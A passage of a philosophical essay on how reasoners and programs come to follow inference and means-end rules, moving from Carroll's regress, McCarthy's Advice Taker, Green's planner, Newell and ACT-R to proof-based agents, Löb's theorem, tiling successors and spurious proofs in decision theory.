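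Birman excludes training because she requires Harry's acceptance of the principle to be both his only reason for inferring in accordance with it and the only explanation of why he does so. Devitt and Roberts answer that by this standard nobody could learn the Fosbury Flop from a description either. That seems right to me, and it is a good reason to call Harry's decision to train rational.

Accepting the principle explains why Harry signed up for the lessons, but the drill explains why he can now instantiate. Suppose the coach had given the same lessons to a second Harry, who had never heard of universal instantiation and came only because his sister had paid for them. If the lessons work on the first Harry, they should work on the second. Similarly, if Harry accepts the principle and decides to have brain surgery that gives him the skill, the surgery explains why he has it. Devitt and Roberts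 also allow this case, though they find it less interesting because it isn't learning.

People can also pick up a skill by observing and practising, without first being given a statement of it. Devitt and Roberts suggest that our ancestors came to reason by universal instantiation through evolution and this kind of learning, long before anyone stated the principle. Kripke and Birman can accept this, because they deny only that someone could get the rule by reasoning from a statement of it. Fine-tuning a language model is more like drilling Harry than telling him something.

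Whether drill would work on Harry is an empirical question, and Devitt and Roberts admit that it might not. They find it hard to imagine a creature advanced enough to grasp the principle of universal instantiation but not to reason by it.

### Telling Ann the means-end principle

The literature on Harry is about logic, and the practical counterpart that follows is constructed here. At 8:30 a friend tells Ann, "If you have an end and believe that an act is a means to it, take the means." Ann sincerely accepts this. To use it, she has to do three things:

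1. *Instantiate it.* She has to get from any end and any act to her own: if I have the end of catching the 9:00, and believe that leaving now is a means to it, leave now.
2. *Detach its consequent.* She has the end and the belief, so she has to conclude: leave now.
3. *Act on the result.* She has to get up and go.

Harry can't take the first of these steps with his principle. But Ann may be excellent at logic, and if she is, she can take the first two, because neither requires her to take a means to an end. People do sometimes reason as a means of finding out what to do, as Ann would here, but an inference doesn't have to be a means to an end. If it did, nobody who lacked the means-end rule could infer anything, and Ann is supposed to be able to draw conclusions about trains.

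Whether she leaves then depends on how she gets from the conclusion "leave now" to leaving. If she acts on such a conclusion only when she wants to do what it directs and sees that leaving is the way to do it, she has to take a means-end step, which she can't do. She needs the means-end rule in order to use the statement of it, as Harry needs universal instantiation. If instead she acts directly on her conclusions about what to do, like the Ann who reliably intends whatever she believes she ought to do, she will leave the house. Like Carrie, she will then have started taking means to her ends because she accepted a principle and reasoned from it.

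So an agent who never takes the means to her ends may still be able to adopt the means-end principle if she can reason from general conditionals and act directly on what she concludes. By contrast, someone who entirely lacked universal instantiation could not acquire it by reasoning from a statement of it.

The Ann who acts directly on her conclusions would at first rely on the sentence her friend gave her, and if she forgot it she would stay in her chair. But unlike Harry, she can train herself. She can follow a general, conditional instruction, so she can keep applying the principle to trains, meals and letters. If Devitt and Roberts are right about skills, taking the means would eventually become automatic, and she would no longer need the sentence.

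Barry also has a practical counterpart, a version of Ann who takes the means to any end her employer sets her but never to her own ends. If her employer makes it part of her job to comply with the means-end principle in her private life, she can see that leaving now is a way of complying, and she will leave.

A coach would be much less help to the Ann who can't act directly on her conclusions. Harry hired his coach to learn to instantiate, so he could already take a means to an end. This Ann might want to learn to take the means to her ends, and know that a coach could teach her, but she wouldn't hire one. Somebody else would have to arrange the lessons. Even then, when the coach said "Leave now", she wouldn't leave if obeying were only a means to learning or to pleasing the coach. The coach would need some response in her that doesn't depend on taking means to ends, such as a habit of obeying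 or copying other people. If she had no such response, the coach could take her by the arm and lead her to the door every morning, hoping she would eventually go by herself. That might work, but her acceptance of the principle wouldn't even have been her reason for starting the lessons.

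## McCarthy's Advice Taker: a program whose goals are sentences

If Ann reasoned well and acted directly on her conclusions about what to do, she could adopt the means-end principle as soon as a friend told it to her. Such people may not exist, but we can easily imagine a computer program that works this way. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, described one called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wanted to be able to improve a program's behaviour just by telling it things, without having to know how it worked inside. Earlier theorem-proving programs had formal sentences as their subject matter, but their programmers had written the methods into the program. McCarthy proposed to put as much as possible into sentences, including the program's goals.

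The Advice Taker, still only a proposal, would work in a cycle. A deduction routine would take a list of sentences and write down what followed from them. If any conclusions were commands, the program would carry them out, and the cycle would begin again.

### Fifteen premises and a trip to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too, so he should walk to the car and drive. The first premises are about where things are. "I" stands for the man, a comma means "and", and an arrow means "if … then":

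1. at(I, desk)
2. at(desk, home)
3. at(car, home)
4. at(home, county)
5. at(airport, county)
6. at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

The next five premises are about walking and driving. Premise 7 is that I can walk between two places if both are in the same walkable area and I am at the starting place. Premise 8 is the same for driving, except that the car must be at the starting place and I must be at the car. In both, p is the starting place, q is the destination and r is the area that contains them. Premise 11 is that I am at a place after going there.

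7. at(I, p), at(p, r), at(q, r), walkable(r) → can(go(p, q, walking))
8. at(I, car), at(car, p), at(p, r), at(q, r), drivable(r) → can(go(p, q, driving))
9. walkable(home)
10. drivable(county)
11. did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)

The goal is a sentence like the others:

12. want(at(I, airport))

The last three premises could be used for almost any problem of this sort. "Canachult" is short for "can achieve ultimately", and canachult(x, y, z) means that when x is true, one can do y, and doing y will eventually make z true. The expression prog(y, u) means doing y and then u.

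13. (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z)
14. canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v)
15. x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

The program can now reason as follows:

- If I am at the desk, I can walk from the desk to the car. (from 2, 3, 7 and 9)
- If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport. (from 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10)
- If I walk to the car I will be at the car, and if I drive to the airport I will be at the airport. (from 11)
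- So from the desk I can get to the car by walking, and from the car I can get to the airport by driving. (from 13)
- So from the desk I can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving. (from 14)
- do(go(desk, car, walking)). (from 1, 12 and 15)

The last line is a command, and the program obeys it.

Premise 15 is a means-end principle, and the program needs it to deduce what to do. It amounts to this: "if you want something, and you can get it by doing one thing and then another, do the first thing". Unlike Dreier's M/E, it ends in "do" rather than "ought". If we deleted it, the program would still have the sentence about wanting to be at the airport, and could still deduce that walking and driving would get it there, but it would never deduce a command. If we then typed premise 15 back in, the program would start taking means to its ends.

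McCarthy describes premise 15 as the one that causes action. It does so only with the help of two procedures that are not on the list. One is the deduction routine, which applies general sentences to particular cases, as Harry could not. The other carries out commands. Without that second procedure, "do(go(desk, car, walking))" would stay in memory beside "at(desk, home)" and have no more effect on anything. We could try to replace the procedure with another premise:

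16. do(y) → do(execute(y))

The program would deduce from this that it should execute the walk, then that it should execute the executing of the walk, and so on, while the man stayed at his desk. Achilles is in the same position when he keeps adding premises to his notebook and the Tortoise never accepts the conclusion.

When McCarthy presented the paper at a conference, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could not possibly follow from the premises. McCarthy replied that the conclusion he intended was the "do" sentence, not "at(I, airport)", and that his model was not so simplified that one could reach the airport by deduction.

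### Calling a taxi instead

In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel doubted that the command followed, because calling a taxi might be cheaper and the man could also cancel his flight. I think he is right that no command follows from the facts about desks, cars and counties. But one does follow once we add premise 15, so his objection is better understood as an objection to that premise. If the program also had premises about taxis, it could deduce both a command to start walking to the car and a command to start phoning for a taxi. Premise 15 has the same fault as the rule under which a man should steal a sapphire ring for his wife, because it ignores what else the agent wants or could do.

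This fault is easier to repair in a sentence than in a procedure, which is the advantage McCarthy hoped for. Someone could replace premise 15 with a version that compares costs without changing the rest of the program.

Bar-Hillel mainly objected that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to find the fifteen it needed, and he did not believe that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy intended the program's intelligence to lie in the procedures that choose the premises. He hoped to describe these procedures in sentences as well, but the program would then need a way to choose when to consult those sentences.

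Bar-Hillel also pointed out that the example leaves out time. Once the man has walked to the car, premise 1 is false. If it stayed in memory, the program would keep deducing that he should walk from his desk to his car. McCarthy's *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963) gave a formal theory of situations and how actions change them, intended for the Advice Taker.

### A plan that comes out of a proof

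Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, used a similar idea of states to make a working planner. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, describes a program called QA3 that proves theorems and keeps track of the example that makes each one true. Suppose a box is at place b and we would like it to be at d. In a slightly simplified form, the program has three axioms:

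- The box is at b in state s₀.
- If the box is at b in state s, it is at c in the state push(b, c, s).
- If the box is at c in state s, it is at d in the state push(c, d, s).

Here push(b, c, s) is a name for the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s. We ask QA3 whether there is any state in which the box is at d. It starts by supposing that there isn't one, and looks for a contradiction. It also attaches a placeholder, which fills up as the proof goes on:

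1. For any s, either the box is not at d in s, or s is an answer.
2. For any s, either the box is not at c in s, or push(c, d, s) is an answer. (from 1 and the third axiom)
3. For any s, either the box is not at b in s, or push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) is an answer. (from 2 and the second axiom)
4. push(c, d, push(b, c, s₀)) is an answer. (from 3 and the first axiom)

Read from the inside out, line 4 is a plan: push the box from b to c, then from c to d.

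However, line 4 only names a state. The box is still at b when the proof is finished, and will stay there until something pushes it. Green mentions that a robot might carry out these actions. In another of his examples, the program proves that there is a state in which a monkey has some bananas, reached by moving a box, climbing it and reaching up. Green adds that the monkey must carry out these functions in order.

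Green's planner doesn't need a counterpart of McCarthy's premise 15. His axioms have no "want" or "do" in them. A person with a goal asks whether a certain state exists, and then a person or a robot treats the answer as a list of things to do. Whether the question serves as a goal depends on how the rest of the system uses the answer. Someone might ask whether the box could end up at the top of the stairs out of curiosity, or because they want to prevent it. The proof would be the same, but a robot that automatically ran every plan it found would push the box to the stairs.

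A proof that a goal can be reached doesn't always give the agent a plan it can carry out. Suppose action i takes an agent from a to either b or c, but we don't know which. From b it can reach the goal by action j, and from c by action k. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, with the answer "i then j, or i then k". This is true, but an agent that has done i still doesn't know which action to do next. To fix this, Green adds axioms for a conditional action, so that the plan becomes "do i, then if you are at b do j, otherwise do k". He also tells the prover to reject "one or the other" answers.

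The institute's robot was a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arms, so it could move things only by pushing them, and they tended to slip. Green therefore thought it would need a large loop in which it made a plan, pushed, backed up, looked at where the object was, compared this with where it should be, and started again. He could imagine formalising the whole loop, including the calls to the theorem prover, but had not attempted it. If somebody did, the prover could presumably produce a proof about the loop, but the robot would still have to run the loop. Green's proofs are about what pushing would achieve, whereas some later theories concern agents that search for proofs about their own actions.

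Green's group also moved some of the robot's knowledge out of sentences and into procedures. To find a path between two places, the prover could call a separate routine written in FORTRAN. Green notes that this had the same effect as storing a separate axiom for every pair of places with a path between them. Other special programs kept track of what had not changed after each action, because proving this every time was slow. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, lists the need to re-establish every unchanged fact after each action as a major disadvantage of Green's method. So the designers had considerable freedom to choose between premises and procedures, and often chose by speed, but they could not do without procedures entirely.

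### A law about agents

McCarthy's program has a means-end principle among its sentences and Green's doesn't, but we could predict what either would do in much the same way. We would look at its goal, see which actions would achieve it according to the program's information, and expect the program to do one of them. Allen Newell (1980) made this kind of prediction the basis of a theory in *The Knowledge Level*, a presidential address published as a journal article in 1982. He starts from the fact that we can describe the same computer at several levels, for example as voltages in circuits or as a program that works on symbols. He adds a level above the program, at which we mention only an agent's goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it.

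Each level has laws of behaviour. The law at this level is the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell deliberately does not specify a mechanism connecting the knowledge and the goal to the action.

Newell's law looks like the means-end principle, but it describes what agents do, and an agent doesn't have to know it. Newell says that we formulate the principle as observers, while agents only use or approximate it. He also matches each part of his theory to something in the underlying program. Knowledge corresponds to symbol structures together with the processes that work on them, and the principle of rationality corresponds to the total process of solving the problem. In the Advice Taker, this process would include the deduction routine, premise 15 and the obeying of commands. In Green's robot,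 it would include the question, the proof and the execution. Newell's law can be true of both, so we can't use it to find out whether a particular agent has the principle stored as a sentence.

His version also avoids the trouble about taxis. Newell uses "selecting" an action to mean putting it on a list of candidates, so if two actions would each achieve the goal, both go on the list. If the man also wants to save money, another principle keeps only the actions that serve both goals. Sometimes no action does. In Newell's example, a princess knows that there is a tiger behind one door of an arena and a beautiful rival behind the other. Her lover must open one of them, and she signals which. We could not tell which door she chose even from a complete account of what she knows and wants. In such cases, we have to look at the program or, for the princess, the brain.

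Newell's law may be true by definition, because he defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that the law correctly predicts its behaviour. If Cara doesn't register for her exam, we seem to have to say that she didn't really know about the form or have the goal. On his account, an agent also knows everything that follows from the sentences it holds, so Carroll's Tortoise would know Z. Newell accepts that the law is only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. This allows for Cara and the Tortoise, but leaves their failures to be explained at the level below. The law is useful for predicting the behaviour of agents in which the combining rule works, but it doesn't explain what the rule consists of or why it sometimes fails.

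### How ACT-R follows instructions

ACT-R is a theory of how the human mind works, written as a computer program, and it specifies what lies below Newell's law. In *Production Compilation*, the cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen explains that ACT-R has two kinds of long-term memory. Declarative memory holds facts, which are open to conscious inspection, and procedural memory holds *production rules*, which are not. A production rule has a condition and an action, and the program can perform the action when the condition matches the current situation. In *What People Learn from Instruction*, Lebiere warns that these rules are tiny pieces of skill rather than logical rules.

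When an ACT-R model learns a new task from instructions, they first go into declarative memory, as facts. One of Taatgen's examples comes from a simulation of air traffic control, in which a person lands planes by pressing keys. The model has this fact:

- The final step in landing a plane is to press Enter.

It also has two production rules, roughly as follows:

- To do a task, retrieve the next instruction.
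- If the instruction is to press Enter, strike the key with the ring finger.

Only the fact is about landing planes. The two rules together can carry out many different instructions about the Enter key. Without the rules, the model could store the whole manual and never land a plane. We could add the fact "when you retrieve an instruction, follow it", but the model would have to retrieve and follow that too.

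A recent extension of ACT-R keeps the same division even though a language model supplies the facts. In *AI-augmented ACT-R modeling in real interfaces*, Bagherzadeh and Tehranchi (2026) used language models to turn written instructions for using software into facts in ACT-R's format. ACT-R's own production rules then retrieved the facts, interpreted them and moved the mouse. After the researchers had checked the facts, a single general-purpose set of production rules completed six different tasks in Windows, and the researchers only had to change the facts to change what the model did.

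In ACT-R an instruction doesn't have to remain a fact. Whenever two production rules operate one after the other, a mechanism called production compilation can combine them, and build in any fact that the first retrieved for the second. In the air traffic example this produces a new rule:

- To land a plane, strike the key with the ring finger.

The model can now land planes without retrieving the instruction, much as we can type a familiar password without recalling it. Devitt and Roberts think something very similar happens when a high jumper learns the Fosbury Flop from a description. But the model has to follow the instruction before it can compile it. So a learner can start to acquire a rule by accepting a statement, provided it already has other rules for using the statement and a mechanism that turns practice into new rules.

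The new rule also includes a belief about means. Before practice, the model had the end of landing the plane and stored the key that would do it as a separate fact. If the designers moved the landing command to another key, correcting the stored fact would not by itself change the compiled rule. ACT-R chooses between new and old rules according to how well they have worked, so the model might have to make some mistakes before it stopped using the wrong key. It is often useful to keep beliefs about means as premises because we can then correct them by telling the agent something.

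### The rock and the process that nobody runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues in his 2008 essay *Created Already In Motion* that a mind can't get all its processes from arguments. His extreme case is a rock, which couldn't run any program, however persuasive, and would never draw a conclusion even if we could keep giving it premises forever.

In the essay's toddler example, the mind can do modus ponens but has no process that sends "fuzzle" acts, such as the rescue, to its action system. Two more beliefs might seem to help:

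- If an act is fuzzle, then sending it to the action system is fuzzle.
- Minds that send fuzzle acts to the action system are more fuzzle than minds that don't.

The first belief only lets the mind conclude that one more thing is fuzzle, which helps it no more than the desire to comply with the means-end principle helped Ann. Yudkowsky says the second belief won't help either, unless the mind already has a process that replaces its own program with any program it believes to be more fuzzle. This exception is significant because a mind with that process could acquire the process it lacks by coming to believe something, whereas telling a rock the same thing would have no effect.

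A commenter called Ari thought the essay only moved the problem. Dynamic 1 is the process that sends fuzzle acts to the action system. The Tortoise could argue that even if a mind contains Dynamic 1, it doesn't follow that the act gets sent. That would require Dynamic 2, which runs Dynamic 1 whenever the mind believes something is fuzzle, then Dynamic 3 to run Dynamic 2, and so on. Yudkowsky replied that dynamics do things rather than say things.

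I think this reply succeeds. A dynamic in Yudkowsky's sense is something that happens, so if fuzzle acts are not reaching the action system, Dynamic 1 is not happening. Ari's wording treats Dynamic 1 as a rule that the mind contains, and a mind could indeed contain such a rule without following it. Dynamic 1 may need other things in order to happen, such as a supply of power, but a power supply is not another rule about fuzzle acts.

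Ari's objection has some force against a different claim, that we can give a machine a dynamic just by writing a program. A program is a text, and something has to run it. If we write Dynamic 1 in Java, the file needs another program, the Java interpreter, to run it, and the interpreter needs a processor. But this series ends after a few steps, because the processor's circuits are arranged so that certain voltages produce others without a further program.

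Another commenter pointed out that a rock can acquire dynamics if we first build a machine out of it. Chip manufacturers do roughly this with silicon. Yudkowsky can agree, because they turn the silicon into a machine without persuading it of anything. A much later comment makes a different objection, that having to start somewhere doesn't show that we have started in the right place. The reply to Ari doesn't answer this, because a mind that sent every fuzzle act to its action system would act without a second process, whether "fuzzle" picked out rescuing toddlers or pushing them onto the tracks.

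## An agent that acts on what it can prove

Green's program proved that a plan would work, and left a person or a robot to carry it out. We can put both jobs into one program. Suppose it has a goal G, an available action b, and a formal theory T, with its own axioms and rules. The program works as follows:

1. Search for a proof in T of "if I do b, then G".
2. If the search finds one, do b.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

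The axioms of T are this agent's premises, and they describe the world, including the agent itself. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can serve as the core of T because we can encode programs and proofs as numbers.

The combining rule is in the code, mainly in line 2. If we deleted that line, T would still prove "if I do b, then G", but the agent would never do b. Unlike McCarthy's Advice Taker, this agent needs no premise about wanting or doing. It also needs no premise about whether T is reliable. If T is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent achieves G whenever it does b, even if nobody has proved that T is sound.

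### Building a successor

Now let b be the action of building a second agent with the same code and theory but a faster computer and more actions to choose from. The first agent will build this successor only if it can prove "if I build it, then G".

The agent can't prove this by working out what the successor will do. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, explains it in *New report* (2015), which announces their paper *Vingean Reflection*. The people who built the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves either, but the wiki entry *Vingean reflection* explains that they could tell from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to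 win.

The first agent therefore has to reason in general terms:

1. If the successor does an action c, then T proves "if the successor does c, then G".
2. If T proves this, it is true.
3. So if the successor does c, then G.

The agent can derive line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is an instance of a new premise, "whatever T proves is true". The agent needs the same premise to approve its own future choices, for example when it decides whether to leave its code unchanged.

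Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors built on the same pattern, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their paper, points out that this is harder than approving a single action, because the first agent has to approve in advance whatever the successor decides to do.

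### Löb's theorem

It seems harmless to add "whatever T proves is true" to T, since anyone who uses T presumably believes it already. In a formal theory, the premise becomes a list of sentences, one for each sentence φ: "if T proves φ, then φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can prove very few of them:

- Löb's theorem: If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In symbols, □φ stands for "T proves φ". If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T also proves φ.

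Suppose that T nevertheless proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Then T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T also proves "if I do b, then G" for every action b. The agent will do whichever action it considers first, even if that action makes G impossible. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem: if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

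The proof of Löb's theorem uses a relative of the self-referring sentence that proved the moon to be made of green cheese. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". We can carry out each of these steps inside T:

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". (from the definition of L)
2. If T proves L, then T proves that T proves L. (T can check proofs)
3. So if T proves L, then T proves φ. (from 1 and 2)
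4. If T proves φ, then φ. (the assumption)
5. So if T proves L, then φ. (from 3 and 4)
6. L. (because 5 is equivalent to L)
7. T proves L. (T can check the proof we have just given)
8. φ. (from 5 and 7)

Only line 4 relies on T being trustworthy about φ. The other steps need only a few basic abilities, such as checking a proof and combining two proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, computer science and game theory have the corresponding features. These logics become inconsistent when we add sentences that refer to themselves, so the paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

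Giving the agent a narrower premise that covers only sentences about its goal does not avoid the problem, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. If T proves "if T proves that c leads to G, then c leads to G", then T already proves that c leads to G, and the first agent could have found that proof without trusting its successor.

A forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, shows a problem this can cause. Each agent in an endless sequence can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or collect a small reward and hand over to the next agent. Ideally, they would all continue, but an agent should continue only if no later agent will explode. The natural argument that none will is that each later agent acts only on what it has proved in Peano arithmetic. To use that argument, the agent would have to prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

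### A tower of theories

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but it doesn't prevent a stronger theory from proving that T is sound. So we can build a tower:

- T₀ is the original theory.
- T₁ is T₀ plus "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every φ.
- T₂ is T₁ plus "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", for every φ.

The sequence continues in the same way, and if T₀ is sound, all the other theories are too. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can approve one that uses T₀.

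An agent that uses T₀ can't approve anything in this way, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can begin a line of at most a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before. This is a poor arrangement for agents that are supposed to improve themselves. Giving the first agent a higher theory would only lengthen the line. Within the tower, we could justify using T₁₀₀ only by appealing to T₁₀₁, which would itself need to be justified.

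Each level of the tower is still useful. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in a working theorem prover. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so large that the prover's ordinary logic can't prove there is one. A more recent project, listed on Reservoir, an index of software for the proof checker Lean, goes up the tower instead of down. One program proposes additions to a theory, and the project accepts only those that pass Lean's checks. One extended theory proves that the base theory is consistent, which the base theory can't do. But Lean checks the extension from outside, so the base theory never has to prove that the extension can be trusted. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues more generally for letting systems modify themselves when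 each modification comes with a proof.

The decline isn't inevitable. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The reply suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a later call for research on tiling, is more interested in systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful. The agent then never has to approve a replacement for that part.

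### How this differs from Carroll's regress

Unlike Carroll's Tortoise, which accepts premises but never takes the step to the conclusion, the proof-based agent acts on what it proves. Whenever it finds a proof that b leads to G, line 2 of its code makes it do b. It can do this despite Löb's theorem, which only prevents it from proving, in the theory it uses, that every such step is safe.

The added premises also fail in different ways. T can prove every conditional that Achilles writes down, including "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" for any P and Q. These conditionals are true and harmless, but adding them doesn't get the Tortoise to Z. Adding the premise that T₀ is sound lets an agent prove new things and build successors it couldn't approve before. But if the agent's theory includes the premise that the theory itself is sound, the agent can prove anything, including false statements.

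The agent with three lines of code acts on its proofs without believing that its reasoning is sound, so a need for that belief cannot be what connects the two problems. The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* holds instead that every agent must have such a belief, outside its formal theory, to apply its reasoning confidently. This resembles the Taking Condition, on which a person is reasoning only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. If the agent did have to consult the belief before acting on a proof, the Tortoise's regress would return.

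The claim is more plausible if it is about what a reasoner is committed to. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) discusses the idea that someone who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to its soundness. If that is right, a designer who accepts T₀ should also accept T₁, and could give the agent T₁ to reason with. But the agent still could not prove that T₁ is sound.

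### Taking the five dollars

So far, the agent's rule has worked well, even though the agent couldn't prove that it would. A slightly different rule makes a serious mistake. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

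- If I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y." If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. This is surprising because the agent gets whichever bill it takes, so we would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

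To see why, let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars". Then:

1. Suppose T proves P.
2. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. So it gets 5 dollars, and the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well. (In formal logic, "if … then" is true whenever the "if" part is false.)
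5. So if T proves P, then P is true.

T can prove all of this from the agent's code and the rule for paying it. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true, so T hasn't proved anything false. The agent's mistake is to treat the second half of P as information about what it would get by taking the 10. Suppose Ann is still in her chair at noon. In the logician's sense, "if Ann left by 8:30, she caught fire" is true, because she didn't leave by 8:30. But this doesn't show that staying in kept her from catching fire. A belief about means has to be about what *would* happen if she left, and the conditionals of T don't express this.

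The simpler agent at the start of this section avoids the mistake because its proof is about the action it then performs. If T is sound and proves "if I do b, then G", the agent gets G when it does b. The five-and-ten agent relies on a conditional about the action it rejects, so it never finds out what that action would have achieved.

Real programs can't search forever, but limiting the search doesn't remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved in 2019 for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. This version applies once the limit is large enough.

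The same circular reasoning can also have good results. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot can read its opponent's code, and it cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself. If T proves that both copies cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement, and both cooperate. Here too the statement is true because the programs act on a proof of it, but their code makes them respond to the proof sensibly.

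### Repairs

An agent that looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever bill the first proof supports, chooses correctly in the original case, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that we could replace the rule for paying the agent with a more complicated one that has the same results. A proof of the bills' real values then has to work through the complications, while the spurious proof can skip them, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

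Another repair is for the agent to do the opposite whenever it finds a proof of what it will do, so that a proof that it will take an action can't lead it to take that action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that this leads to "troll bridge" problems instead. In the usual story, a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's theory is inconsistent. Suppose the theory proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if it had also found a conflicting proof, but then its theory would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the theory proves that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. The theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore doesn't cross, even though its theory is consistent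 and the troll would have let it.

We could also make the agent uncertain about its own action. This at least avoids a problem for agents that use probabilities. Such an agent usually evaluates an action by calculating how likely each result is given that it takes the action, and if it is certain that it won't, the calculation divides zero by zero. But some uncertainty isn't enough to give it sensible estimates. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. When it considers taking that action, it concludes that it must be damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset, so it rates the best action as bad.

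The agent could learn better estimates by occasionally taking each action at random, as long as it can't predict when. This often helps, but an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read her source code. She might gain from stealing as a rare, unpredictable exception, but if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would know and wouldn't hire her.

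Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that procedure is running. This suits the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, because changing one copy's choice changes the other's. But they had no fully satisfactory way to formalise it. A designer can compare the two bills by imagining a different agent in the same place and seeing how much it gets. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent can't do this so easily, because it is part of the world it is reasoning about.

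### Trust without proof

Agents that work with probabilities may find it easier to trust themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. An agent can't always know its own probabilities exactly, because it might consider the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below one half". Their system therefore lets the agent know them only to within an arbitrarily small margin, but the system isn't computable.

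A real agent hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, handles this by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, so that nobody can easily win money by betting against them. Demski and colleagues think logical induction helps with reasoning about oneself, but its early probabilities can be almost anything. An attempt to build a suitable decision theory on it didn't produce a theorem about trust.

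Demski and colleagues instead sketch proofs about agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their initial beliefs. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, so it has no later decisions to trust. In another version, it chooses actions one at a time, but the proof assumes that the agent already thinks its own decisions are good, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

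Their most realistic version assumes only that the agent knows it will later take the action its rule ranks highest. Even so, the agent must value "whatever action my rule picks" at least as highly as the best action it could name. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent can now hold a premise about its own reliability without contradicting itself, but the result still requires assuming that premise.

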